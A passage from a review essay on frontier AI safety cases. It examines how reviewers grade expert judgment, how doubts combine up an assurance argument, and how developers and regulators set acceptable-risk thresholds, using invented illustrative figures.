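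Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found much less agreement in ordinary use. Pairs of experienced reviewers graded evidence from three systematic reviews. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another, and in the third the reviewers agreed 58 per cent of the time. They had the most difficulty agreeing on imprecision, with kappas of about 0.2 throughout.

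The reviewers struggled to grade imprecision when nobody had set a threshold for an important effect, and when there was no pooled result with a single confidence interval. AI safety cases often lack both the threshold and the pooled result. Some reviewers also rated any evidence at all "low" and kept "very low" for its complete absence. This difference in how reviewers used the scale would affect most ratings of expert judgment. An AI developer could avoid some of these problems by setting the threshold and defining the bottom two ratings before grading begins. It could then have at least two people grade independently and publish all their ratings.

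Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to check whether a single reviewer is consistent. Keynes's measure has a second form, log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E*)], which must give the same number as the first. If a reviewer estimates the probabilities in both forms and the results differ, she knows that at least one set of estimates needs another look. Bloomfield and Rushby don't test whether different reviewers arrive at similar numbers.

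*The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to testing GRADE against a probabilistic method. The researchers turned GRADE into a checklist whose answers feed a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities according to fixed rules. Two researchers who used it independently agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 for the overall rating. But when a newcomer using the network and an experienced GRADE user rated 15 reviews, kappa was only 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after the researchers adjusted the network, but they tested the adjusted version on the same reviews, so this figure may overstate how well the two methods agree.

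In nearly all the remaining disagreements about the overall rating, the network gave the lower one. One reason was that it added up small doubts that the experienced rater had judged too minor to lower the rating by a level. Neither approach is obviously wrong. Several small doubts about a safety case can amount to a large one, but a network with badly chosen weights will make the same mistake every time, even though its users agree perfectly with each other.

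For most leaf claims, reviewers would do well to work through the GRADE reasons first, because the checklist is easier to apply and people have tested it. They can then estimate a likelihood ratio, as a range, for the few claims on which the decision depends. A reviewer who starts at 50 per cent and can't say whether the panel's ratio is nearer to 1 or to 4 should report her updated probability as a range from 50 to 80 per cent.

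### Clinical levels in AI research

A few AI researchers have borrowed medicine's levels of evidence directly. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) lists ten types of evidence and matches five of them to clinical levels in a column headed "GRADE/CEBM". It puts systematic reviews at level 1, controlled experiments at level 2 and expert judgment at level 5. But neither GRADE nor the ranking from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) now has a level for expert opinion.

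PRISM also differs from a safety case in its purpose, which is to measure which types of evidence AI models prefer. In about 397,000 forced choices by seven models, expert judgment ranked between fifth and eighth of the ten types. The framework warns of "Expert Judgment Collapse" when a model ranks expert judgment below eighth, and it has another warning for models that almost always prefer systematic reviews. So although expert judgment has the lowest clinical level in the table, PRISM treats it as a risk when a model largely disregards experts. PRISM therefore doesn't justify putting an expert's estimate at level 5 of a safety case.

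*Med-R²* (2025) describes a system that retrieves medical literature to answer clinical questions and uses a hierarchy of evidence to set priorities when sources conflict. The hierarchy ranks expert opinion lowest, on the grounds that it is highly susceptible to bias. This is reasonable for sorting published articles, but it provides no way to give more weight to an expert who has explained her reasons.

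*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) comes closest to the adaptation of GRADE. It reviews methods that inspect each input to an AI system and then decide which model or component should handle it, and it adapts all five of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty. Descriptive findings start at high certainty. Claims that one family of methods outperforms another start at low, because the original researchers chose their own baselines. Every comparative claim ends at low or very low. Those ratings may well be accurate, but they show again that a four-level scale distinguishes little between claims when nearly all the evidence is weak.

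Other researchers have avoided a single ranking. Lee and colleagues describe their seven families of evidence as overlapping and do not rank them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers systems that predict how an environment will change, sorts evidence by what it concerns: the model's predictions, the plans that use them, the resulting behaviour, or sustained operation. It records directness separately and warns against treating directness as a ranking of quality. In safety case terms, the invented benchmark is evidence about the model, while the invented claim is about what people will do with the model.

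A scheme from genetics may suit safety cases better than any of these. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) defines its tiers by what would make a curator stop accepting an item. Curators accept high-credibility evidence unless comparably strong evidence contradicts it. They accept medium-credibility evidence only when an independent source or a different type of evidence corroborates it. Under the second rule, the invented panel's estimates would remain on file but could not support a claim until a trial or some other separate source corroborated them. Another expert who had read the same study would not count as a separate source.

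Whichever scale a developer uses, someone summarising the claim is likely to leave out the rating. To address this problem in scientific papers, Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes stating both what the evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not support. For the invented panel, the supported statement might be "five of six experts who relied on a study of an earlier model expect an uplift below 5 points", and the unsupported one is the leaf claim itself, "this model gives novices no meaningful help with hazardous laboratory work".

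## Carrying judgments up to the main safety claim

After grading a leaf claim, reviewers still need to determine how that grade affects the claims above it. In most safety cases, a claim holds only if everything beneath it holds, so a single doubtful judgment can leave the main claim in doubt even if the rest of the case is well supported. Reviewers can estimate how much that judgment weakens the main claim in several ways, which can give very different answers for the same case.

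### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two rules for Assurance 2.0, both for use only after reviewers have checked the argument's logic and dealt with its defeaters. The first multiplies the confidence in each component:

P(parent claim) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

This is correct if the components are independent. The second rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 − *p*:

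P(parent claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, so this lower limit holds however the components are related. If it comes out negative, it counts as zero.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a cyberattack case. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Each supporting claim needs evidence and a side-claim, which states a condition for the evidence to count. For example, a side-claim might state that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A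 further side-claim, that the three steps follow one another without delay, brings the total to seven components.

With illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent in the three items of evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims, multiplying the confidences gave 20 per cent for the fragment and adding the doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then asked what it would take for the fragment to reach 95 per cent. If all seven components have the same confidence *p*, multiplying requires *p*⁷ = 0.95 and adding doubts requires 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05. Both give a *p* of about 99.3 per cent. They thought it would be extremely difficult to be that confident about any of the seven, and a full safety case is much larger. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9 per cent.

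Suppose that one of an argument's seven components is the invented panel's judgment that the model's uplift is below 5 points, held with 80 per cent confidence. That figure is generous, since the reviewer who started at even odds reached only 67 per cent after reading the panel's report. If the other six components are each held with 99.3 per cent confidence, confidence in the whole argument falls from 95 per cent to 77 per cent when the confidences are multiplied, or to 76 per cent when the doubts are added. Even if the other six were certain, confidence in the whole argument could not exceed 80 per cent.

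### The lowest-rated outcome

GRADE panels have a similar problem when they have rated the evidence for each outcome and need one overall rating. They use the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. If there is high-certainty evidence that a drug prevents strokes but only low-certainty evidence about fatal bleeding, the overall rating is low.

The exception is an outcome that could not change the decision. Suppose the low-certainty evidence concerned a possible extra benefit, such as shorter hospital stays. If preventing strokes were enough to justify the drug, the panel could leave the overall rating at high.

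If GRADE's rule were translated into probabilities, confidence in a safety case would equal confidence in its weakest component. The table compares this rule with the two Assurance 2.0 rules.

| Confidence in the seven components | Adding doubts | Multiplying | Weakest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Six at 99.3%, one at 80% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| All at 80% | 0% | 21% | 80% |

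If every component has to hold, the true figure must lie between those in the first and last columns. The choice of rule hardly matters when one judgment is weak, because the range is narrow, but it matters a great deal when seven are.

The weakest-component rule misleads when many parts are doubtful, because seven doubtful judgments score no worse than one. This matters less in medicine, where a panel weighs outcomes against each other and does not need to be right about all of them at once. Multiplying the confidence levels is too pessimistic when the parts tend to succeed or fail together. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget might support detection, revision and shutdown, so a company that does one well will probably do the others well. Adding up the doubts never overstates confidence, but in a large case the resulting confidence soon falls to zero, which is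 no use to reviewers.

Both Assurance 2.0 rules also penalise thoroughness. A developer who splits a vague claim into five explicit ones, each slightly uncertain, may get a lower figure than one who leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the figure by hand to allow for this, but that adds another judgment to the case.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use, because the figure for the main claim was always very low and hardly depended on how the argument was built. They now choose a calculation based on how the components are related. For the seven-day fragment they still multiply, because each step builds on the one before and its estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

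For an argument divided by hazard, they average the confidence in each claim, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. In their example, three groups of hazards carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and confidence in the claims about them is 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The weighted average is 90.5 per cent. But it would still be 82.5 per cent if confidence in the third claim were zero, so an average can hide the kind of weak judgment that a reviewer is looking for.

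### The case against numbers

Calculations other than averages can also hide weak evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 techniques and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them was strongly unfavourable. The technique being tested scored the support for the system's safety at 0.765 out of 1, barely below the 0.801 it gave when the evidence on every hazard was favourable. The score fell to 0.079 when they described the same system with 19 of its hazards merged into one, although the evidence had not changed.

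Another technique rated a list of hazards as highly trustworthy if, among other things, someone independent had checked it and the company had information on its engineers' competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a list compiled by one engineer and checked by another, both known to be incompetent. The list could still get the top rating, because the company's records of their incompetence would count as information on their competence.

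Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques worked. Most of the original papers offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another reported a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about the technique. Many techniques also relied on experts for their inputs, without good evidence that those inputs were accurate. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

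Safety practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. Thirteen had negative views of these methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities.

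Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Graydon and Holloway's examples do not affect their method, because reviewers must judge an argument sound before calculating anything. A claim with strongly unfavourable evidence would fail that check. This answers the extreme cases, but it is less help when a panel is 80 per cent confident in a judgment, since some reviewers would accept that as sound and others would not. Their report also does not include a controlled study of whether reviewers make better decisions with the new calculations.

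Their other defence is that the absolute figures for higher-level claims mean little, and that reviewers should use them only to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software for Assurance 2.0, assessors do not use the calculated doubt for overall decisions.

In the seven-part argument, raising confidence in the panel's claim from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the product from 77 to 86 per cent, while removing all doubt about one of the other six claims would add only half a point. The developer should therefore work on the panel's claim first, even if the panel's 80 per cent were really 70 or 85. Comparing two companies' overall figures would be much less reliable than comparing claims within one argument, because one company may have written down more of its assumptions.

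### A second line of argument

GRADE's exception suggests another way to deal with a weak judgment, which is to arrange the case so that the main claim doesn't depend on it alone. A developer can support the same claim with two lines of argument that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts:

doubt about the claim = *d*₁ × *d*₂

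In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent gives a combined doubt of 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent.

They then suppose that reviewers are only 90 per cent confident that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Multiplying again gives 89.5 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because it treats the claim as having no support if the methods turn out to be related. If reviewers instead fell back on the testing result in that case, their overall confidence would be about 99 per cent.

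Shared assumptions weaken a safety case more when they could undermine both lines of evidence at once. Suppose the developer in the running example adds a randomised trial of the release model, which by itself gives 90 per cent confidence that the uplift is below 5 points. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the trial and the panel were independent, the 10 per cent doubt left by the trial and the 20 per cent left by the panel would multiply to 2 per cent. Confidence would then rise to 98 per cent in the leaf claim and 94 per cent in the seven-part argument.

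But both lines rely on the same harmless stand-in task. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that the task is too different from hazardous work for either result to count as evidence, and that the 80 and 90 per cent figures already reflect that chance.

| | Panel | Trial | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence if the task is a good stand-in | 87% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Confidence after allowing for the 8% chance that it is not | 80% | 90% | 92% |

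Adding the panel to the trial now raises confidence in the leaf claim by only 2 percentage points, and confidence in the seven-part argument reaches 88 per cent instead of 94. A third or fourth study using the same task could never raise confidence in the leaf claim above 92 per cent, though a study using a different task could.

Reviewers often won't know how far the doubts about two lines overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions about the overlap to see whether the difference matters. If the panel's doubts were all among the trial's, or the reverse, the combined confidence would be that of the stronger line, 90 per cent. For more complicated links they recommend a Bayesian network, built by hand for the particular argument. They made up the probabilities in their own example, and they think the relationships a network shows often matter more than the exact values.

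### Separating doubt from ignorance

An expert who gives a claim an 80 per cent probability may have strong evidence on both sides and think it favours the claim by four to one, or she may have almost no evidence, with the little she has leaning the same way. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends tools that distinguish these two cases.

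Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Belief is the share of sides you know have a star, which is one in six. Plausibility is the share that could have a star, which is four in six because all three hidden sides might have one. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from your ignorance of the hidden sides, and it closes as you see more of them.

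An analyst can record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a claim is true, certainty that it is false, and ignorance. For the invented claim, an expert who says 80 per cent might mean (0.80, 0.20, 0) or (0.08, 0.02, 0.90). In the second case, Belief (the first number) is 8 per cent and Plausibility (the first number plus ignorance) is 98 per cent. Someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know which the expert meant. Lohn therefore suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

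The questions are easy to add to an elicitation form, but calculating with the answers is harder. Lohn warns that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which has several competing rules for combining evidence. Graydon and Holloway found that some techniques using the theory give implausible results, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it a poor fit for the logical steps in the middle of a safety case. Lohn also lists other tools, including fuzzy sets, possibility theory and probability boxes.

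A simpler option for a reviewer who only wants to avoid false precision is to carry a range through the argument. If confidence in the panel's claim could reasonably be from 50 to 90 per cent, the product for the seven-part argument runs from 48 to 86 per cent. That range shows that the result depends mostly on the panel's judgment.

### Claiming less

A developer can also rewrite the claim so that the existing evidence supports it better. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is less reassuring, but the developer can be more confident that it is true. In the running example, the developer might replace "uplift is below 5 points" with "uplift is below 15 points", or restrict the claim to the first three months after release.

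The rest of the case then has to change too. If the main claim needed an uplift below 5 points, a leaf claim about 15 points no longer supports it, so the developer has to add safeguards or accept a weaker main claim. Otherwise the same doubt remains at a different step of the argument.

Rewriting the claim doesn't change the risk from the system either. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R* that allows for the argument being wrong:

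*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong)

*P* is confidence in the argument, and the other two terms are the risk if it is right and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the chance of severe harm is 1 in 100,000 if the seven-part argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong (both figures are invented). With 77 per cent confidence, the overall risk is about 24 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A weaker claim would be right more often, but if even that claim failed, the model would probably be more dangerous. Weakening the claim should therefore leave the total risk unchanged, but it lets the developer describe its evidence honestly.

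### Leaving less to judgment

All of these methods take the uncertain judgments as given. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers could have avoided some of these judgments. They think AI safety cases rely too much on tests at deployment and neglect the earlier work that safety engineers do. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

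Safety engineers start by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. They eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. They record the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for a model that could help someone make weapons. The hazard begins with dangerous material in the training data, which developers can't remove completely because there is so much data. Developers can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and document the risk that remains. The safety case contains evidence from each stage, including monitoring after release.

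Aviation shows how much knowledge of a system's design and construction can add to testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers would need about a billion hours without a failure, or roughly 115,000 years, to show this by testing alone. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50 per cent chance of another *n*. If what engineers know about the design and construction already justifies 95 per cent confidence that there are no critical faults, the same test supports a forecast about ten times as long.

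The best reply on behalf of AI developers is that they can't get that confidence in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby say it requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a frontier model. A developer who filters the training data or changes the training method still has to test the finished model to find out what effect that had. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that some hazards can't be designed out and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI. They also acknowledge that earlier work on AI safety cases mentions steps before and after deployment, though in little detail.

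Trying to justify a deployment decision can also lead to changes in a system's design. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products, and ended up changing both the system and the decision. But a real company might find such changes too expensive so late in development. Barrett and colleagues also note that frontier developers do not supply model safety cases that customers could build on.

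The reply shows that AI developers can't do without tests and expert judgment, but they should still look for designs that need less of either. In the running example, the developer could offer detailed laboratory help only to verified institutions. The leaf claim about novices would then depend much less on ten experts' estimates of uplift and much more on whether the identity checks work. The developer could test those checks by hiring people to try to get past them and counting how many succeed.

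## Setting the level of acceptable risk

A developer that has built and checked its argument may be able to roughly estimate the remaining risk, but it still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Experts can help with the estimate, but the decision is a value judgment, on which a virologist has no special authority. Panels easily confuse the two questions, for instance when an expert calls a model's uplift "negligible", which can mean that the uplift is small or that it is acceptable.

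In medicine, experts and patients can answer the second question differently. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 63 physicians and 61 patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The drug warfarin prevents some of these strokes but causes bleeding. On average, patients would accept up to 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years, while physicians would accept 10.3. Patients thought warfarin worthwhile if it prevented at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people, while physicians wanted it to prevent at least 2.5.

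Suppose warfarin caused 14 extra bleeds per 100 people (an invented figure). The average patient would accept that risk and the average physician would not, even if both were sure of the figure, so more research on bleeding could not settle their disagreement. The patients also differed a good deal among themselves, so their average is an imperfect guide to what any one of them wants. *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, a later study of 152 patients and 164 physicians, also found that the two groups' preferences differed.

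### How guideline panels handle values

Guyatt advises panels to start with evidence about what patients value, then choose the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. Schünemann and colleagues say that ideally this evidence comes from a systematic review of studies of patients' preferences, and the panel also consults patients directly. The US Institute of Medicine's standards call for including patients on the panel. Schünemann and colleagues want panels to discuss whether these patients represent typical patients, a particular group or the general public.

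Such studies are scarce, so many panels rely on what their doctors have learned from talking to patients. Zeng (2024) describes a survey that asked members of a *BMJ* guideline panel what they believed patients valued, to help the panel interpret the benefits and harms of plasma exchange. A survey like this records the panel's assumptions, but the warfarin study shows why doctors' preferences are a poor substitute for patients'. GRADE users can also rate the certainty of evidence about patients' values, as Zhang, Alonso-Coello and colleagues explain in *GRADE guidance for rating the certainty of a body of evidence*.

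Panels then write down the values they assumed. Schünemann and colleagues describe two groups within one guideline project that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug. The stroke group recommended clopidogrel, stating that it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The group for diseased limb arteries recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Schünemann and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because readers can see that the groups disagreed about values, not about the trial.

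GRADE's newest guidance on thresholds turns values into numbers. Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, explain how it works. A panel gives each outcome a disutility, from 0 for full health to 1 for death, preferably based on studies of what patients prefer. It then calculates the change in risk that separates a trivial effect from a small one:

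threshold = 0.073 − (0.061 × disutility)

Similar formulas separate small from moderate effects and moderate from large ones. The table applies them to a treatment that changes the risk of each of two outcomes by 70 cases per 1,000 people.

| | Blood clot in a deep vein | Bleeding inside the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Disutility | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| An effect is trivial below | 47 per 1,000 | 19 per 1,000 |
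| It is small up to | 119 per 1,000 | 52 per 1,000 |
| It is moderate up to | 224 per 1,000 | 100 per 1,000 |
| A change of 70 per 1,000 is | Small | Moderate |

The coefficients come from a study that used hypothetical scenarios, so they may not suit every decision. A panel can also ask experts to name the thresholds directly, but Suzumura and colleagues want them to do this without knowing the treatment's actual effect. Otherwise the experts might choose a threshold that gives the answer they prefer. The developer in the running example took the same precaution by fixing its 5-point threshold in advance.

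Medicine differs from frontier AI in who bears the risk and who can refuse it. A patient who takes warfarin gets both the protection and the risk of bleeding, and a conditional recommendation lets each patient choose. People harmed by the misuse of an AI model may never have used it, and they can't opt out of its release. A developer therefore needs to know how much risk the people exposed to it would accept, as well as what its customers want.

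### What developers and the EU Code say about acceptable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Developers have mostly responded with capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes the promise as a starting point for its proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that organisations in other fields typically base their criteria on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

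The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that the right cyber threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the category in version 3.0.

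OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if its developer lets only a few vetted customers use it.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to a limit on risk, but a reader can't tell how much harm is "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework with this wording 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The assessors wanted the company to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. They conceded that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, but pointed out that a company operates with some risk tolerance whether or not it states one.

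Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they use different baselines. If each company compares its model with those its rivals have already released, every release may look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Ten releases that each add a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 would together add 1 in 500.

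The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, developers have to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on model capabilities, and compare their risk estimates with those tiers. They should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code makes it harder for a developer to loosen its limit just before a release, but each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and can choose a loose limit at the start.

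### The risk behind a capability threshold

A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold when somebody has judged that a model with that capability would make the risk too high. Anterola and colleagues show which estimates connect the two, using a method that builds on SaferAI's. For each route to harm, they multiply the attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm expected in a world without AI to find how much AI adds, then adjust that amount for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify exposes the public to more misuse than one available only to trusted customers.

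In the running example, the developer chose 5 percentage points as the threshold for meaningful uplift but never explained why. Suppose that experts now supply the missing estimates, all of them invented. They think ten people a year will attempt an attack that involves the hazardous laboratory work. If one of them completes that work, the chance that every other step succeeds and the attack kills more than 50 people is 1 in 1,000. With the panel's median uplift of 2 points, and assuming that uplift on the stand-in task carries over fully to the hazardous work, the added risk per year is

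10 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

Nobody can say whether this is acceptable without a limit to compare it with.

| Limit on the added risk per year | A risk of 1 in 5,000 | Largest uplift within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Passes | 10 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | Fails | 1 point |

The company has to state how much risk it believes the public should bear. Asking the experts to think more about laboratories can't settle the matter, because their estimates are the same in both rows.

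On these estimates, an uplift of 5 points adds a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, so by setting the threshold at 5 points, the developer had been prepared to accept that much risk without writing it down. If 50 people a year made an attempt instead of ten, the same threshold would allow an added risk of 1 in 400. A capability threshold can therefore become too loose even if the model stays the same, because more people try to misuse it.

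Disagreements about facts still matter. If the expert who estimated an uplift of 25 points is right, the added risk is 1 in 400 and the model fails under both limits.

Developers have good reason to prefer capability thresholds for everyday use, because they can test what a model does before release but can't observe how many people will try to misuse it. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and often give a wide range instead of a clear cutoff. A developer can still set the capability threshold by working backwards from a limit on risk, as in the last column of the table. If it publishes the calculation, a reviewer can challenge the limit and each estimate separately.

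### Proposals for a common limit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. Raman and colleagues offer principles for setting thresholds. They want thresholds to cover more risks than most company frameworks do, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They ask developers to compare a model with a suitable base case, estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and agree on thresholds with people outside the company. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than better ones after the harm has occurred.

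They also recommend a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates. If a developer would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 but thinks its estimate could be ten times too low, it should release the model only if the estimate is below 1 in 10,000. A safety case should state the limit and the margin separately, because the limit is a value judgment, while the margin depends on how uncertain the evidence is. The margin can then shrink as the evidence improves, without raising the level of accepted risk.

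Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would have to meet, though any company could set a stricter threshold. They worry that a company with weak thresholds puts pressure on its rivals to match them. For severity, they refer to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Those definitions set a level of severity, but not the probability at which a release becomes unacceptable.

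Their method works best for cyberattacks, but even there they chose most of the inputs themselves for illustration. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for existing harm from cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to support any numerical minimum. A real developer with a leaf claim like the invented one would therefore struggle to defend the numbers in the calculation above.

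Expected harm is also a debatable measure. A developer who chooses it assumes that a small chance of 1,000 deaths at once is as bad as the same expected number of deaths spread over many accidents, but a person may reasonably object more to the first. If a successful attack in the running example killed 1,000 people on average, the added risk would be 0.2 deaths a year, which sounds smaller than the risk from many household products.

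Another option is to borrow a limit from an industry that already has one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core, and the limit in aviation is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One advantage of a borrowed figure is that the company didn't invent it to suit its own product.

However, each of these figures is set per unit, such as a reactor-year or a flight hour, so the total risk depends on the number of units. If the world had 400 reactors and all of them only just met the nuclear benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 per cent a year. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year (an illustrative figure), one catastrophic failure per billion hours would mean a 5 per cent chance of one each year. An AI developer would have to decide whether its limit applied to each conversation,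 each model or the whole industry, because the total risk allowed would differ enormously. The benefits and the people exposed also differ between technologies, so a society's acceptance of a 1 in 10,000 risk for a reactor doesn't imply that it accepts the same risk for a chatbot.

### The Oxford survey on thresholds

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford have asked experts how to set such limits (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 (43.8 per cent) took part. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers also ran an open online consultation with 45 participants.

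The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions, but were neutral on whether a company should be barred from releasing a system that exceeds one.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a problem | 1.23 |
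| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should be based on thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
| They should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| They should reflect the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

The three approaches rated about 0.6 were almost equally popular, but none was very popular. The experts also doubted whether thresholds from other industries apply to AI (0.82), although many had mildly favoured using them.

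They gave more support to a system with two limits, which some other industries already use. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one need no further action. Between the limits, a company has to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the limits were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million a year. The invented model, at 1 in 5,000, would fall between them, so the developer would have to add a safeguard such as identity checks or show that doing so would cost far too much for the benefit.

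Participants from companies were neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the other participants leaned in favour (0.70).

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Many participants skipped questions, and only about 115 answered those near the end. Some understood the key terms differently, and the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Nearly a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States.

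The survey is good evidence of what this group thought about procedure in late 2024, but it doesn't support any particular limit, because nobody asked the experts to name one. Even if all 166 had chosen 1 in 10,000, that would have shown what risk they were willing to accept, much as the warfarin study did for physicians, but it wouldn't have given them a mandate to accept that risk for everyone else.

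### A Delphi study of 272 experts

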